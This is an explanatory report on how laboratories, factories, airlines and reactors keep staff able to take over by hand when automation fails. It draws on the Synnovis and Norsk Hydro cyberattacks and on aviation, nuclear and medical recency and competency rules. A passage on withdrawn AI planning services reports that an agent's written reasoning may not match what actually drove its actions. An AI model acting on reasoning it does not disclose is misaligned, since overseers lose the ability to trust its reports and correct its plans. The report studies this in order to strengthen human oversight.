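The figures for GPs were worse. The Independent's *Thousands of blood test samples set to be destroyed after NHS cyberattack* quotes a message in which Synnovis told GPs it could process up to 400 of their samples a day, down from about 10,000. More samples kept arriving than it could handle. A laboratory that switches to manual work therefore also needs a way to stop or slow incoming samples, or they will spoil while waiting.

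These numbers are weak evidence about skill. Synnovis blamed the fall in capacity on paper and manual processes, and none of the official updates suggests that staff had forgotten how to run a test. The bottleneck seems to have been information. A correct result is useless, or even dangerous, if nobody can tell whose blood it came from. Asking technicians to take 50 samples from arrival to report without the computer system would reveal this weakness, whereas testing whether they can still prepare a sample by hand would not.

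According to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024), the examination of tissue samples and cervical smears was still running normally in the first week. The update doesn't explain why. Perhaps the systems for this work were separate, or perhaps it relied less on computers.

The hospitals coped mainly by doing less and getting help. They reserved half of the remaining capacity for the two worst-affected hospital trusts, and GPs could order only urgent blood tests. Other laboratories took over some of the work. Synnovis' part-owner, the testing company SYNLAB, sent staff from its other UK laboratories and from 12 other countries. The NHS blood service supplied extra universal-type blood, which doctors can give to most patients without matching it first, and appealed for more donors. In the first week, surgeons at other hospitals used 18 donated organs that the affected trusts would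 otherwise have transplanted.

Patients faced delays under these measures. NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024) reported that the two trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures by late September. King's College Hospital later recorded a death in which a delayed blood test result was one of the contributing factors, though the hospital could not determine whether the attack had directly affected the outcome.

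### Paper, old equipment and spare hands

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro kept more of its work going after an attack on 19 March 2019. *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by 'Extensive Cyber-Attack'* (Meyer, 2019) reported that the company switched to manual operation "as far as possible" the same day. Two days later, the unit that shapes aluminium into components was running at 50% of capacity, the unit that makes metal sheets was running mostly as normal, and the Norwegian smelters were partly on manual control as a precaution (Insurance Journal, 2019). Hydro later said that all its businesses except the components unit had produced close to normal amounts, but only through labour-intensive manual procedures.

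In Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*, the company describes how its plants managed:

- In Belgium, a sales manager happened to print the whole order book a few hours before anyone discovered the attack. The plant built a complete manual system around it.
- In Hamburg, the team that manages materials had an emergency plan, and months earlier had printed lists of its 16,000 spare parts.
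- In the UK, staff took orders by fax and on WhatsApp, and the technical department drew plans with pencils and rulers.
- In Denmark, the IT team bought a server and 25 new computers, wrote a simple system for the factory floor, tested it, and trained people to use it at four plants.
- In Neuss, in Germany, an expert in the company's business software kept the plant supplied with IT support, a role that he took on by chance.

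The Belgian and Hamburg plants both kept going with printouts, but only Hamburg had planned to. If the Belgian sales manager had printed the order book a week earlier, or not at all, the plant would have been much worse off. A laboratory can get the same protection by regularly printing a list of its samples, where they are, and what still has to be done to them. If the robot works quickly, the list may need updating every hour, so a separate computer that the main system can't alter may be more practical than paper.

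The British plant also needed the fax machine it had kept and people who could still draw a plan by hand. In an automated laboratory, the equivalents are hand pipettes in good condition and instruments that can be operated from their own panels. A skilled technician can't take over if the manual equipment is gone or hasn't been calibrated for two years.

Hydro chose these examples itself while trying to reassure customers, so they probably leave out improvisations that failed, and they don't show how much each measure helped. Hydro may have coped better than Synnovis because a smelter or rolling mill makes large amounts of much the same product, while a pathology laboratory handles thousands of small samples a day, each from a different person and with its own order. Paper is much easier to use for large uniform batches than for thousands of separate items. If this explanation is right, a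 laboratory whose robots process many different samples should expect to do no better than Synnovis, and should decide in advance which tenth of its work it would keep.

### Handing the work back

Repairing the automation adds to the work because people also have to keep the manual process running. SYNLAB's *Cyber Attack Update* (2024) describes staff working largely by hand while others rebuilt more than 60 interconnected computer systems. SYNLAB restored services in stages, starting with core chemistry and blood-cell tests at some hospitals, and expected blood transfusion services to return fully only in the early autumn. Hydro checked and cleaned every computer and server in the company, and used back-ups to rebuild those the attackers had encrypted.

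Someone also has to transfer the records left over from the manual period. NHS England said services had returned by the end of 2024, but The Record's *Ransomware attack continues to disrupt healthcare in London nearly two years later* (2026) found that one mental health trust, South London and Maudsley, was still ordering tests and receiving results without an electronic link. Staff phoned through critical results and uploaded the full reports by hand. By early January 2026, the trust estimated that delays had affected the entry of 161,560 reports into patients' records. It had logged 122 safety incidents involving incorrect, missing or late results, and warned of copying errors and mistaken identity.

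A bad handover could ruin samples within minutes. Suppose technicians finish a plate by hand, but the scheduling software still lists it as half prepared. If an engineer restarts the robot from that point, it will add the second reagent again. To prevent this, staff have to enter their manual steps before the restart or remove every plate they touched. They should also run some samples with known results, since a repaired pump may still deliver the wrong volume.

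Little systematic evidence exists on how well organisations prepare people to take over when automation fails. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, is examining how hospitals prepare staff for the loss of electronic patient records and expects to report in spring 2027 (*Electronic patient record systems*).

### When an AI service is withdrawn

A laboratory that rents the AI system planning its experiments can lose that system while every robot still works. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) lists reasons AI systems disappear, including withdrawal by the supplier, action by regulators, public backlash, a serious incident and cost. The laboratory can't restore the service itself and may not know whether it will return.

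A failure is easy to notice if the service stops. A change is harder to notice if the supplier replaces the model with another that accepts the same requests, because the experiments continue but the new model may choose them differently. Making the process safe should be fairly easy in most cases, since the robots can finish the experiments in progress and then stop.

Reconstructing the state is likely to be much harder. Staff need to know what the system had planned and why, including which possibilities it had ruled out. Mitchell and colleagues note that the information an AI agent generates as it works is long and dense, and is spread across components that can change or disappear. An agent's written reasoning may not match what determined its actions, and in practice it can be impossible to find out why it changed a plan. If only the supplier has this material, the laboratory may lose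 it along with the service. The laboratory can avoid that by saving its own copy of every request, answer and result, with a short note by a scientist on the purpose of each batch.

When automation fails, people have to choose the experiments themselves. Frimpong argues that organisations often expect human ability to return once a system has gone, but that they may lack skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in their own judgement. The claim rests on a 2018 study led by Rinta-Kahila, and Frimpong's own examples provide little direct evidence. For example, Amazon gave up an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to penalise women's applications, but Frimpong acknowledges that no independent account shows how the tool had affected recruiters' judgement. The argument is plausible, and research on programmers who learned with an AI assistant supports part of it, but it is unknown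 how quickly scientists would recover their ability to plan experiments.

A laboratory may also withdraw its AI system because someone has found that it was wrong. Going back to human planning is not enough in that case, because, as Frimpong points out, the system's outputs can remain in the organisation's records and staff may keep using its categories as informal good practice. If the planner had misread results for months, the scientists who replace it could inherit a list of "failed" conditions that nobody tested properly. Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawals that includes preserving a record of the decisions the system influenced, reviewing what went wrong, and naming someone who remains responsible afterwards.

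Outside help may also be less useful than it was in London, where Synnovis could send work to laboratories whose systems the attackers had not touched. If a supplier withdraws a widely used AI model, neighbouring laboratories may lose it on the same day and all look for the same few experienced planners. A laboratory could instead keep a simple planning method that it controls, such as a fixed grid of conditions for the robots to work through. This would probably waste some experiments, but it would keep the robots running while scientists worked out what to do next.

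## Rules that require regular manual work

Hand pipettes and printed sample lists are useful only if someone on duty can still do the work by hand. To keep people's skills up, aviation, nuclear power and health care have recency rules, which let people do a task only if they have done it often enough recently. People keep up the skill by using it on the job, and those who use it too little must practise again, in some cases under supervision, before they may do the task.

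A recency rule has to set a period, define what counts as practice, and provide a way to requalify after a lapse. Most such rules don't measure how well anyone performs, so a supervisor only has to check a logbook.

However, the supervisor has to check each technician's record in time. If a laboratory had a 90-day rule, two technicians who had not prepared a plate by hand for a year would have lapsed nine months before the robot stopped. If nobody noticed until it stopped at two in the morning, the rule would only forbid the two people present from saving the samples. The US rule for airline crews avoids this by binding the employer as well as the pilot, so the airline has to check each pilot's record before assigning that pilot to a flight.

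### Pilots

The general US rules for pilots are in *Recent flight experience*, a section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A separate section, *Pilot qualification*, covers airline crews.

| To do this | A pilot needs this practice | Within this period | After a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry passengers by day | Three takeoffs and three landings | The previous 90 days | Make them by day without passengers, or in an approved simulator course |
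| Carry passengers at night | Three takeoffs and three landings at night, each to a full stop | The previous 90 days | Make them at night without passengers, or in an approved simulator course |
| Fly on instruments | Six instrument approaches, holding patterns, and finding and following courses with electronic navigation | The six calendar months before the month of the flight | Make up the tasks in simulated conditions; if the lapse exceeds six months, pass a proficiency check |
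| Use night-vision goggles with passengers | Several tasks, including three switches to flying without goggles and back | The two calendar months before the month of the flight | Fly without passengers for up to two more months; after that, pass a proficiency check |
| Fly for an airline | Three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft | The previous 90 days | Make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot |

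Under the general passenger rules, the pilot must have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls", so a landing with an instructor's help doesn't count. The practice must also be in an aircraft of the same category and class as the one that will carry passengers, and of the same type if that type requires a special rating. A pilot can therefore meet the rules for one aircraft but not another, or for day flights but not night flights.

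Pilots who have lapsed on landings can regain the right on their own, but they may not take passengers while doing so, which limits the harm if their skill has faded. Pilots who have lapsed on instrument flying, in which they rely on their displays because they may be unable to see outside, have six months to log the missing tasks in a simulator or while wearing a device that blocks their view. After that, an examiner, an authorized instructor or another approved person has to test them.

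The rule for night-vision goggles is the closest to manual reversion because pilots must practise the switch itself, going from goggles to unaided sight and back three times. A laboratory could similarly count only practice sessions in which a technician takes over a half-finished plate from the robot and then hands it back. Preparing a plate by hand from the start would not give technicians practice in finding out what the robot has done and updating its records.

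The night rule is looser for experienced pilots of some jet and turboprop aircraft that need more than one crew member. Pilots can rely on night landings from the past six months if they have at least 1,500 flight hours, have flown that type for 15 hours in the past 90 days and meet a few other conditions. This fits the evidence that well-practised people lose skill more slowly, though the exemption also depends on recent flying in the same type of aircraft.

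Airline pilots whose recent flying experience has lapsed need more than three ordinary landings to requalify. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach in the poorest visibility the airline is authorized for. The check pilot must certify that the pilot is proficient and can require further manoeuvres. In a simulator, a qualified person must fill every required position, and the crew may not use the controls that skip to the next approach.

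The everyday requirement for airline pilots is less exact. The airline rule does not include the phrase "sole manipulator", which appears in eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, a rule for a different group of commercial operators. It also does not specify how much of an approach the pilot must fly by hand. A pilot could presumably satisfy it by taking over from the autopilot shortly before each landing, which would give practice at touching down but very little at the rest of the flight.

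### Hand flying as advice

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has tried to fill this gap with advice. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), an FAA safety alert to airlines, reports that an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. It warns that pilots who use the autopilot and automatic throttle continuously could become less able to recover the aircraft quickly from an undesired state.

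The FAA recommends that airlines give all pilots opportunities to fly by hand, both on ordinary flights and in training. It suggests that pilots do this during quiet periods and in airspace where aircraft don't fly with reduced vertical separation, and that they use the automation when they are busy or when a procedure requires great precision. It also notes that on flights with extra crew, such as long-haul flights, some pilots may get less practice because more people share the same few opportunities.

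The alert encourages hand flying but sets no minimum amount or time period, and pilots face no penalty for not doing it. An airline can meet the recommendation by changing its written policy, even if its pilots rarely switch off the autopilot. A laboratory that only encourages staff to work by hand should expect uneven results, since the busiest people will have the least time for it and those who doubt their skill may avoid it.

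### Reactor operators

The eCFR's *Conditions of licenses* requires operators of US nuclear power plants to actively perform their duties for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts (56 or 60 hours) every calendar quarter. At reactors that don't produce power, such as research reactors, the minimum is four hours a quarter. Under the eCFR's definitions, shifts count only if the person holds a crew position that requires a licence, so an instructor or manager who only observes in the control room gets no credit.

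Operators who fall short keep their licence but may not use it. To return, they must work at least 40 hours of shifts under the direction of a licensed operator, in the position they will fill. These hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all shift handover procedures. The plant must also certify that the operator's qualifications are current. At reactors that don't produce power, six hours are enough.

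The requirement to tour the plant and take part in handovers suggests that the rule is partly meant to keep people up to date on the plant's condition. Someone who has been away for months may remember how a pump works but not know that it is out for repair. Similarly, a laboratory technician may be able to do the work but not know what state the samples are in.

Time on shift is weaker evidence of practice than a count of landings, because an operator can spend 60 hours at a plant that runs steadily and barely touch the controls. The shift rule preserves familiarity with normal operation better than the ability to handle a fault. In an automated laboratory, it would give full credit to technicians who supervise the robot every day but never pipette by hand.

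Counting by calendar quarter also permits long gaps. An operator who works 12-hour shifts on the first five days of January and the last five days of June meets the minimum in both quarters, despite having more than five months off in between. The rule for landings prevents gaps this long because its 90-day period ends on the day of the task. The instrument rule has a milder version of the problem, because approaches flown on 1 January still count for a flight on 31 July.

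The shift minimum was still in force in July 2026, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is changing its rules for operators. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists a revision of the regulations that contain the minimum, with a proposal due in April 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes a separate change, an optional and less prescriptive way to license new plants. CustomsMobile's *Conditions of operator and senior operator licenses*, a copy of the federal text, shows that operators at such plants must maintain or re-establish proficiency under their own plant's arrangements. This could let a plant match the practice to its own design, which makes sense if new reactors need less human intervention. However, regulators will have to judge whether each plant's arrangements are good enough, which is harder than counting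 shifts.

### Health workers in Australia

Australian health workers have to meet recency standards to become or stay registered. Main and Anderson (2023), in *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, explain that practitioners need enough recent practice in the area where they intend to work, and an adequate connection with their profession. The national scheme covers 16 professions, and the law requires their boards to develop these standards. The boards generally review the standards every five years.

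The area of work matters because someone can be busy and still out of practice. Main and Anderson mention people who work very few hours, people who want to change to a different kind of work, and people who have left for family, illness or research. In the French study of emergency procedures on infants, doctors who treated patients every day had still lost a rare skill. Hours worked in a profession are therefore a poor measure of whether someone can do a particular task.

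Main and Anderson looked for evidence on how long people can be away from work before their competence should be assessed. They found 12 relevant studies from 2015 to 2022 but no clear consensus. Reviews in 2012 and 2015 had not found one either. Most of the studies tested novices or recent graduates who were still working, so they provide little evidence about experienced people returning after a break.

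Only one of the 12 looked at a real absence, that of British eye surgeons who had stopped routine cataract operations for eight months during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 29% reported difficulties when they started again, and less experienced surgeons reported more. Only one in nine had a formal plan for returning. Nobody tested the surgeons, so the figures would leave out those whose skill had faded without their noticing.

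An older US study tested 62 doctors who wanted to return to practice. Fifteen were competent with little or no further education, 43 needed a structured course, and four needed to go back to hospital training. Doctors who were older or had been away longer performed worse. All 62 had entered a programme for returning doctors, so the proportions may not apply to others, but the results show why a regulator might not want to rely on a doctor's former qualifications.

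### Where the intervals come from

Casner and colleagues see the influence of an instrument flying experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer in today's aviation rules. People in the experiment forgot procedures faster than they lost the skill of controlling the aircraft. The researchers advised regulators that pilots who learn the physical skills well need to practise them only occasionally, but need to practise the mental skills more often, however well they first learned them. Casner and colleagues point out that US pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in clear weather, but lose the right to fly on instruments after only six months.

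The intervals don't consistently match how fast people forget. A pilot carrying passengers needs landings from the past 90 days, but the limit for instrument tasks remains six months, even though people in the experiment had already lost much of their procedural skill after four. The severity of a possible accident and the convenience of a round number probably matter as much as the speed of forgetting.

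By Tatel's estimates, an average person who doesn't use a skill at all falls to the 32nd percentile of the original group for accuracy after 90 days, and to the 24th after six months. Pilots probably lose less, because they train far more thoroughly than most people in those studies. But for a recruit who has just learned to prepare plates by hand, 90 days without practice could already be too long.

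### Whether occasional practice slows the loss

Tatel provides the broadest test, comparing results from people who had occasional chances to perform the skill during the break with results from people who had no reported chances. Accuracy loss grew 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly when people had such chances. The average loss across all accuracy results was 0.08 a month. If people without practice lose accuracy at roughly that rate, occasional practice would cut the loss to about 0.02 a month. After six months, the part of the loss that builds up over time would be 0.12 instead of 0.48.

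For scores that combine speed and accuracy, the difference was also 0.06 a month, but there were few results and chance could explain it. For speed, there was almost no difference, but only 29 speed results involved occasional practice, so Tatel could easily have missed an effect. Occasional practice may help people stay accurate without keeping them fast, which would be a serious limitation when two technicians have ten minutes to finish a plate.

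Several things make the accuracy estimate uncertain:

- Only 83 of the accuracy results, or 10%, involved occasional practice, and Tatel was mostly comparing different studies with different tasks and people.
- Many of the "chances to perform" were earlier tests. If the same people came back after one month and again after six, the one-month test counted as practice for the six-month result. People who return for a second test may differ from those who drop out.
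- In other cases, people merely had access to practice equipment, such as a medical simulator, and may not have used it.
- Some researchers probably failed to report practice that did take place. This would make the two groups look more alike than they were, and so hide part of the benefit.

These problems could push the estimate in either direction, so 0.06 is a rough guide at best. The result is plausible and agrees with the Army's experience with cannon crews, many of whom practised between tests and passed more tasks after six months than after four. But Tatel didn't measure how much people practised or how they spaced it, so his result can't show whether three landings in 90 days are too few, enough, or more than needed.

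Studies of health workers give some support to practice on the job. Main and Anderson describe 127 doctors who took a course in bedside ultrasound and used it more afterwards. Their median scores doubled from 36 to 72 points during the course and had dropped by only two to seven points eight months later. The study had no comparison group that went without ultrasound for those months. In other research, trainee surgeons on research leave who kept operating while on call felt more confident about difficult operations than those who did only bedside care. This finding is about confidence, which can differ widely from skill.

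In a study of 27 trainee surgeons led by Nathwani (2017), some trainees had regular tests of basic surgical skills during their research years. When they returned, they made fewer errors in following rules than the untested trainees, but just as many errors in their overall approach to the operation. If the same holds for laboratory work, repeating the manual method would help technicians remember the order of the reagents but not decide which plates to save.

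Ebbatson found that recent flying matters more to airline pilots' skill than career hours, which supports recency rules in general. But the long-haul captains in the Munich simulator experiment had been landing about ten times in 90 days, more than three times the US minimum, and about a quarter of them still drifted beyond the licensing limit. Landings on flights that the autopilot mostly flies may not maintain the skill of flying an approach.

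Practice protects only the part of the skill that people use. Most of the pilots Casner and colleagues tested sometimes flew by hand, but with the flight director on, so they didn't have to work out from the separate instruments which way to steer. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep their instrument scanning sharp.

A technician who pipettes by hand while a screen shows the next well would have the same problem, because they would practise pipetting but not remembering which wells are full. To practise the whole task, they would have to turn off the screen and keep track on paper.

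In Casner's study, pilots who said they practised did no better on the arrival and approach than those who didn't. This is weak evidence against practice, because only two of the 16 ever flew with both the autopilot and the flight director off, and the results relied on pilots' own accounts of their habits.

### Objections to routine manual work

An obvious objection to these rules is that manual work on real operations adds risk and cost. The FAA acknowledges that automatic flight systems have improved safety, so each hour of hand flying gives up some of that benefit. Similarly, manual pipetting gives up precision in a laboratory where the robot pipettes more precisely than people do.

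Supporters of hand flying can reply that pilots will have to fly by hand at some point anyway, and that it is better for them to make their mistakes on a quiet flight with a colleague watching and a working autopilot within reach. Nobody seems to have measured whether this practice prevents more accidents than it causes errors, so weighing the two is a matter of judgement. The case for practice is strongest where the automation fails fairly often or a failed takeover would be disastrous.

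People can also practise without risking anything valuable. Pilots can make their landings in approved simulators. Technicians can prepare a copy by hand of a plate that the robot has already finished and compare the results. At 24 minutes a plate, three plates every 90 days would take each technician 72 minutes of pipetting, or six hours for a team of five, plus preparation and the cost of the reagents. The reactor rule takes much more time, at 56 to 60 hours a quarter, but it adds little work for people on regular shifts and mainly burdens licence holders who have another job.

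A more difficult objection is that people choose easy conditions for practice, and the FAA recommends quiet periods for it. But automation often fails in bad conditions, when the people who take over are busy, tired or confused. In the experiment by Casner and colleagues, pilots had the most trouble with speed during the busy minutes after they broke off a landing, which practice during a calm cruise doesn't reproduce.

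Regulators have partly dealt with this by specifying the conditions. The rules require night landings for night flights, and airline pilots who have lapsed must handle an engine failure. But pilots who never lapse can meet the 90-day rule with three landings in good weather every time, so those who barely stay current may never have to practice an engine failure under this rule. Easy practice probably still helps with the physical part of a task, and beginners need to start with it. A laboratory could use ordinary plates for the routine count and require at least one session a year to start with a half-finished plate and an incomplete log.

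Finally, counting events shows little about how well people did them. Three rough landings satisfy the general passenger rule as well as three good ones, and no one has to watch them. People may repeat the same mistake and become more confident in it. Unless someone checks the volumes, a technician could log a plate a week for years without learning that they draw up slightly too little liquid.

The usual defence of counting practice sessions is that the count works as a filter. Checking a logbook takes minutes, so an employer can do it for everyone and reserve expensive observation for people who have lapsed. In aviation and nuclear power, separate examinations also catch some of those who practise badly. Laboratories have an advantage over airlines because a practice plate with known contents shows how accurate the work was. They could count only plates within a set tolerance, so that a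 technician whose pipetting had drifted would lapse even after preparing one every week.

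## Periodic tests of competence

A competency assessment is a scheduled test or observation of whether a person can still do a task to standard. Laboratories need these assessments because logbooks show how often technicians have done manual work, but not whether they could finish a plate by hand if the automation stopped partway through. Unlike a recency rule, an assessment can also clear people who have practised little but kept the skill.

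Periodic tests detect faded skills before a real failure exposes them, and a poor result triggers retraining. They also give staff a reason to practise, because few people want to fail in front of a colleague. Taking a test also strengthens the skill being tested, as the next section explains.

### Reactor operators

US nuclear plants test their operators on a repeating schedule set out in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*. Each plant runs a requalification programme that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has approved. A programme lasts at most 24 months, and the next one must follow promptly.

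In each programme, operators must pass a comprehensive written examination. They must also pass a yearly operating test, showing that they understand the plant and can carry out the necessary actions. The test samples from a fixed list of abilities in another section of the eCFR, including identifying and responding to alarms, interpreting instrument readings, and working the controls in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. Supervisors or training staff also observe operators and evaluate how they handle real or simulated emergencies.

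When operators fail, the NRC can require them to complete more training, and to prove that they have completed it, before they return to licensed duties. Plants must provide an accelerated programme for anyone whose evaluations clearly show a need for it.

Besides the tests, the standard programme requires operators to practise specific tasks at the controls. Every year, where the plant's design allows it, they must practise starting up and shutting down the reactor, controlling the water supply to the steam generators manually, changing the reactor's power by at least 10% under manual control, and responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power. Every two years they must practise responding to further faults, including a failure of an automatic system that controls the nuclear reaction. They can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant.

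These rules come close to requiring manual reversion, but they leave some gaps. The manual tasks are part of the training, and the yearly test only samples from the broader list of abilities. Senior operators get credit for directing a task while someone else works the controls. When a plant uses its real control panel to simulate an emergency, operators only have to discuss what they would do. The NRC can also approve a programme based on a plant's systematic analysis of its own training needs, in place of the standard list.

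### Staff in clinical laboratories

Technicians who test patients' samples in the United States work under rules based on the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, known as CLIA. For tests of moderate complexity, eCFR's *Part 493—Laboratory Requirements* lists six methods that a laboratory must use to assess its staff:

- Watch them directly as they run routine patient tests, including how they handle the samples.
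- Monitor how they record and report results.
- Review their worksheets, quality control records, proficiency testing results and maintenance records.
- Watch them maintain the instruments and check that the instruments work.
- Have them test samples whose results the laboratory or an outside body already knows.
- Assess their problem-solving skills.

The laboratory must evaluate each person at least twice in the first year of testing patients' samples, and at least once a year after that. The six methods apply to every test a person performs, even if one machine runs several of them, according to *Assessing Personnel Competency*, a guide from CMS, the US agency that runs the programme. Training and ordinary staff appraisals don't count as assessments. Good results in proficiency testing, where an outside body sends samples for the laboratory to analyse, aren't enough either, because they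 cover only some of the six methods. CMS suggests spreading the assessments over the year and combining them with routine work.

These provisions don't set a pass mark or explain how to assess problem-solving, so two laboratories could comply while holding their staff to very different standards. They also exempt research laboratories that don't report results on individual patients, so most automated research laboratories would adopt such a system only by choice.

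The bigger problem for returning to manual work is that assessors watch routine work. If a machine normally runs a test, they watch the technician load the samples and check the machine. When a laboratory changes its method or instruments, it must re-evaluate staff on the new method before they report patients' results, but the provisions don't require anyone to stay competent in the old one. A laboratory that installs a robot could complete every assessment honestly each year while its staff forgot how to do the work by hand.

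The six methods are a minimum, so a laboratory can close this gap itself by listing the manual method as a separate test and assessing staff on it every year, as if it still used that method for patients.

### Filling runs with growth medium

Manufacturers of sterile medicines test their people and equipment together. In a process simulation, staff run the normal filling process with a nutrient liquid instead of the drug. They then keep the filled containers warm for some days so that any microbes that got in will grow.

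The European Union sets out its requirements in Annex 1 of its guide to good manufacturing practice. It revised the annex in August 2022, and most of the changes came into force a year later, according to *What are the GMP Requirements for Sterile Production according to Annex 1?*, a page from a training provider. *Can sterile drug manufacturers implement EU GMP Annex 1 requirements before August*, an article from the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains how the revision made the simulation harder to pass. Previously, if a run of more than 5,000 units produced one contaminated unit, the manufacturer had to investigate and consider repeating the run. Now a single contaminated unit fails the run, and the manufacturer has to find and correct the cause and then complete three successful runs in a row.

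Manufacturers repeat the simulation twice a year and include the interventions people typically make during production, according to *GMP Annex 1 the impact on air monitoring program*, a trade article in Med-Tech News.

This is a better test of aseptic technique than watching someone work, because the person who breaks a rule often can't tell, and an observer may miss it too. But it tests the process only as it normally runs. If a machine fills the vials and people only clear jams, a clean run shows that they can clear jams without contaminating anything, but not that they could fill vials by hand. The result also reflects the whole team's work, so it is weak evidence of any one person's skill.

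A clean run is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the process contaminates one unit in 5,000 on average, a run of 5,000 units has about a 37% chance of being clean. At that rate, three clean runs in a row would happen by luck only about 5% of the time, which is a good reason to require three after a failure. A single 96-well plate is a much weaker test of aseptic technique, because a technician who contaminates one well in 100 would pass it 38% of the time.

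### Airline pilots

Airline pilots also have to pass regular proficiency checks, mostly in simulators. How well a pass reflects manual flying skill depends on what the check includes. In 2016, the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight, and that it was poorly placed to determine how often they flew manually (described in Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*).

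The long-haul captains who drifted outside the licensing limits on the simulated approach to Munich were all working airline pilots, so they had presumably passed their latest checks. That suggests pilots can stay qualified even when their manual flying is below standard.

### What a pass proves

A test of a rare emergency procedure shows how much a result depends on what the examiner counts. *Simulation‐Based Mastery Learning Improves Emergency Medicine Residents' Ability to Perform Emergency Cricothyrotomy* (Loke, Rogers and Salzman, 2026) reports on 56 emergency medicine trainees who were trained to cut an airway through the front of the neck, which doctors do when they can't get air into a patient any other way. The trainees worked on a mannequin, and an examiner scored them on a checklist of 27 steps. Twelve emergency doctors and trauma surgeons set the pass mark at 26.

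Before the course, nobody passed, and the average score was 14.3. The trainees then watched a 12-minute video and practised individually with an instructor for 30 minutes. About ten weeks later, 33 of the 56 trainees passed. The other 23 all passed after another 30 minutes of practice. This approach, in which people keep practising until they meet a fixed standard, is called mastery learning. Five months after the test, only 40 of the 56 still met the standard.

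That sounds like a serious loss, since 16 doctors could no longer perform a life-saving operation to standard. The results for individual steps look less alarming:

| Step | Correct about ten weeks after training | Correct five months later |
|---|---|---|
| Wash hands | 77% | 98% |
| Document the procedure | 82% | 95% |
| Gather extra intubation supplies | 48% | 55% |
| Confirm by touch where to cut | 91% | 88% |
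| Widen the opening | 91% | 88% |
| Secure the tube | 96% | 86% |
| Insert the tube | 100% | 100% |
| Start ventilating the patient | 100% | 100% |

At five months, the trainees missed 74 steps in total, 25 of which were gathering extra intubation supplies. All 56 inserted the tube, started ventilation and checked that the tube was in the right place. The checklist gave every step the same weight, so a person who missed two minor preparatory steps failed, while one who missed a single vital step passed. A laboratory can avoid this by naming a few critical steps, such as adding the reagents in the right order, and failing anyone who misses one of them.

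The table also suggests that people correct the mistakes a test reveals. Hand-washing and documentation improved between the two tests, and Loke and colleagues suggest that the trainees may have reflected on their performance and studied on their own. The extra practice that 23 of them received probably helped too. The trainees got worse at securing the tube, perhaps because nearly all of them had done it correctly the first time and had no reason to work on it.

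Most studies of emergency physicians' skills rely on simulators and checklists, which can leave out difficulties of treating real patients. One mannequin didn't bleed, for example, and bleeding could make the real operation considerably harder. Some of the 37 studies that Oskar and colleagues reviewed used published scoring methods that other researchers had validated, while others used new methods without discussing whether the scores were valid. Seven recorded how often doctors went on to use the skill with patients, and only one reported how the procedure changed a patient's treatment. Passing such a test is good evidence that someone can complete the checklist on a mannequin, but weaker evidence that they can treat a patient.

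Luck also affects a short test. Suppose a technician in good practice prepares 95% of plates within tolerance, and one whose skill has faded prepares 60%. On a one-plate test, the second technician would pass 60% of the time. Requiring three good plates in a row cuts that to 22%, but it also cuts the first technician's chance of passing from 95% to 86%. In a small study led by Ahn (2016), which Oskar and colleagues review, trainees counted as competent only after two flawless attempts in a row with a device for inserting breathing tubes. They kept the skill for six months.

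### Testing people without the machine

A technician who does well with the machine running may do badly without it. Gan and Gan, an economist and a researcher at Redwood Research, use a mathematical model to show how wide this gap could become in an organisation whose staff look for errors with an automated checker. In their example, staff with the best checker catch 99.3% of errors while it works but 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped paying for routine practice. Staff with the worst checker catch 86.8% while it works and 75.0% when it fails. An assessor who tested both teams only with their checkers on would therefore rank the first team higher, though it would do worse in an emergency. The model's inputs are invented, so these figures don't predict what would happen in any particular organisation.

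Gan and Gan propose testing people without the checker, on cases they haven't seen, some of which contain planted errors. In a laboratory where an AI system plans the experiments, an assessor could ask scientists to review 200 proposed experiments, half with a planted flaw. One experiment might need more liquid than a well can hold, and another might rest on a misread result. The assessor has to count false alarms as well as missed flaws, because a scientist who rejected every experiment would catch all the flaws.

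Gan and Gan combine the two counts into one score, the sensitivity index d′, which is a different measure from the effect size d:

d′ = z(share of flaws caught) − z(share of good cases wrongly rejected)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. A scientist who catches half of the flaws and wrongly rejects 5% of good experiments has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. To catch 90% of the flaws at the same false-alarm rate, the scientist would need a d′ of 2.926.

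Even a test with 200 cases is imprecise. Gan and Gan estimate that with 100 flawed and 100 good cases, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. A scientist who really catches 50% of flaws could therefore easily get a score equivalent to catching anywhere from about 31% to 69%. The test can distinguish that scientist from one who catches 90%, but it can't show whether either has got slightly worse since last year. To measure gradual decay, a laboratory would need more cases, longer intervals between tests, or pooled results from several people.

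### Tests that people can see coming

People usually know when a periodic test will take place and roughly what it will contain. They can practise the week before, so the result shows their best performance rather than how they would perform on an ordinary night. They also know that something is about to go wrong, so the test doesn't check whether they would notice the failure, which is the first step of a takeover.

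The Air France 447 co-pilots had practised for stalls knowing that the warning was coming. Training on a few familiar failures may also explain why the 747 pilots who had practised for puzzling instrument readings handled them no better than the others. Neither case proves that predictable tests are useless, because nobody knows how the same pilots would have done without any training.

Unannounced tests don't always produce worse results. In the study led by Ander (2004), trainees retested without warning at 6 and 12 months could still use three airway devices a year after training. Each device had a time limit of 30 to 60 seconds. The devices may be easy to use, and the trainees only had to insert them, not recognize that a patient needed one.

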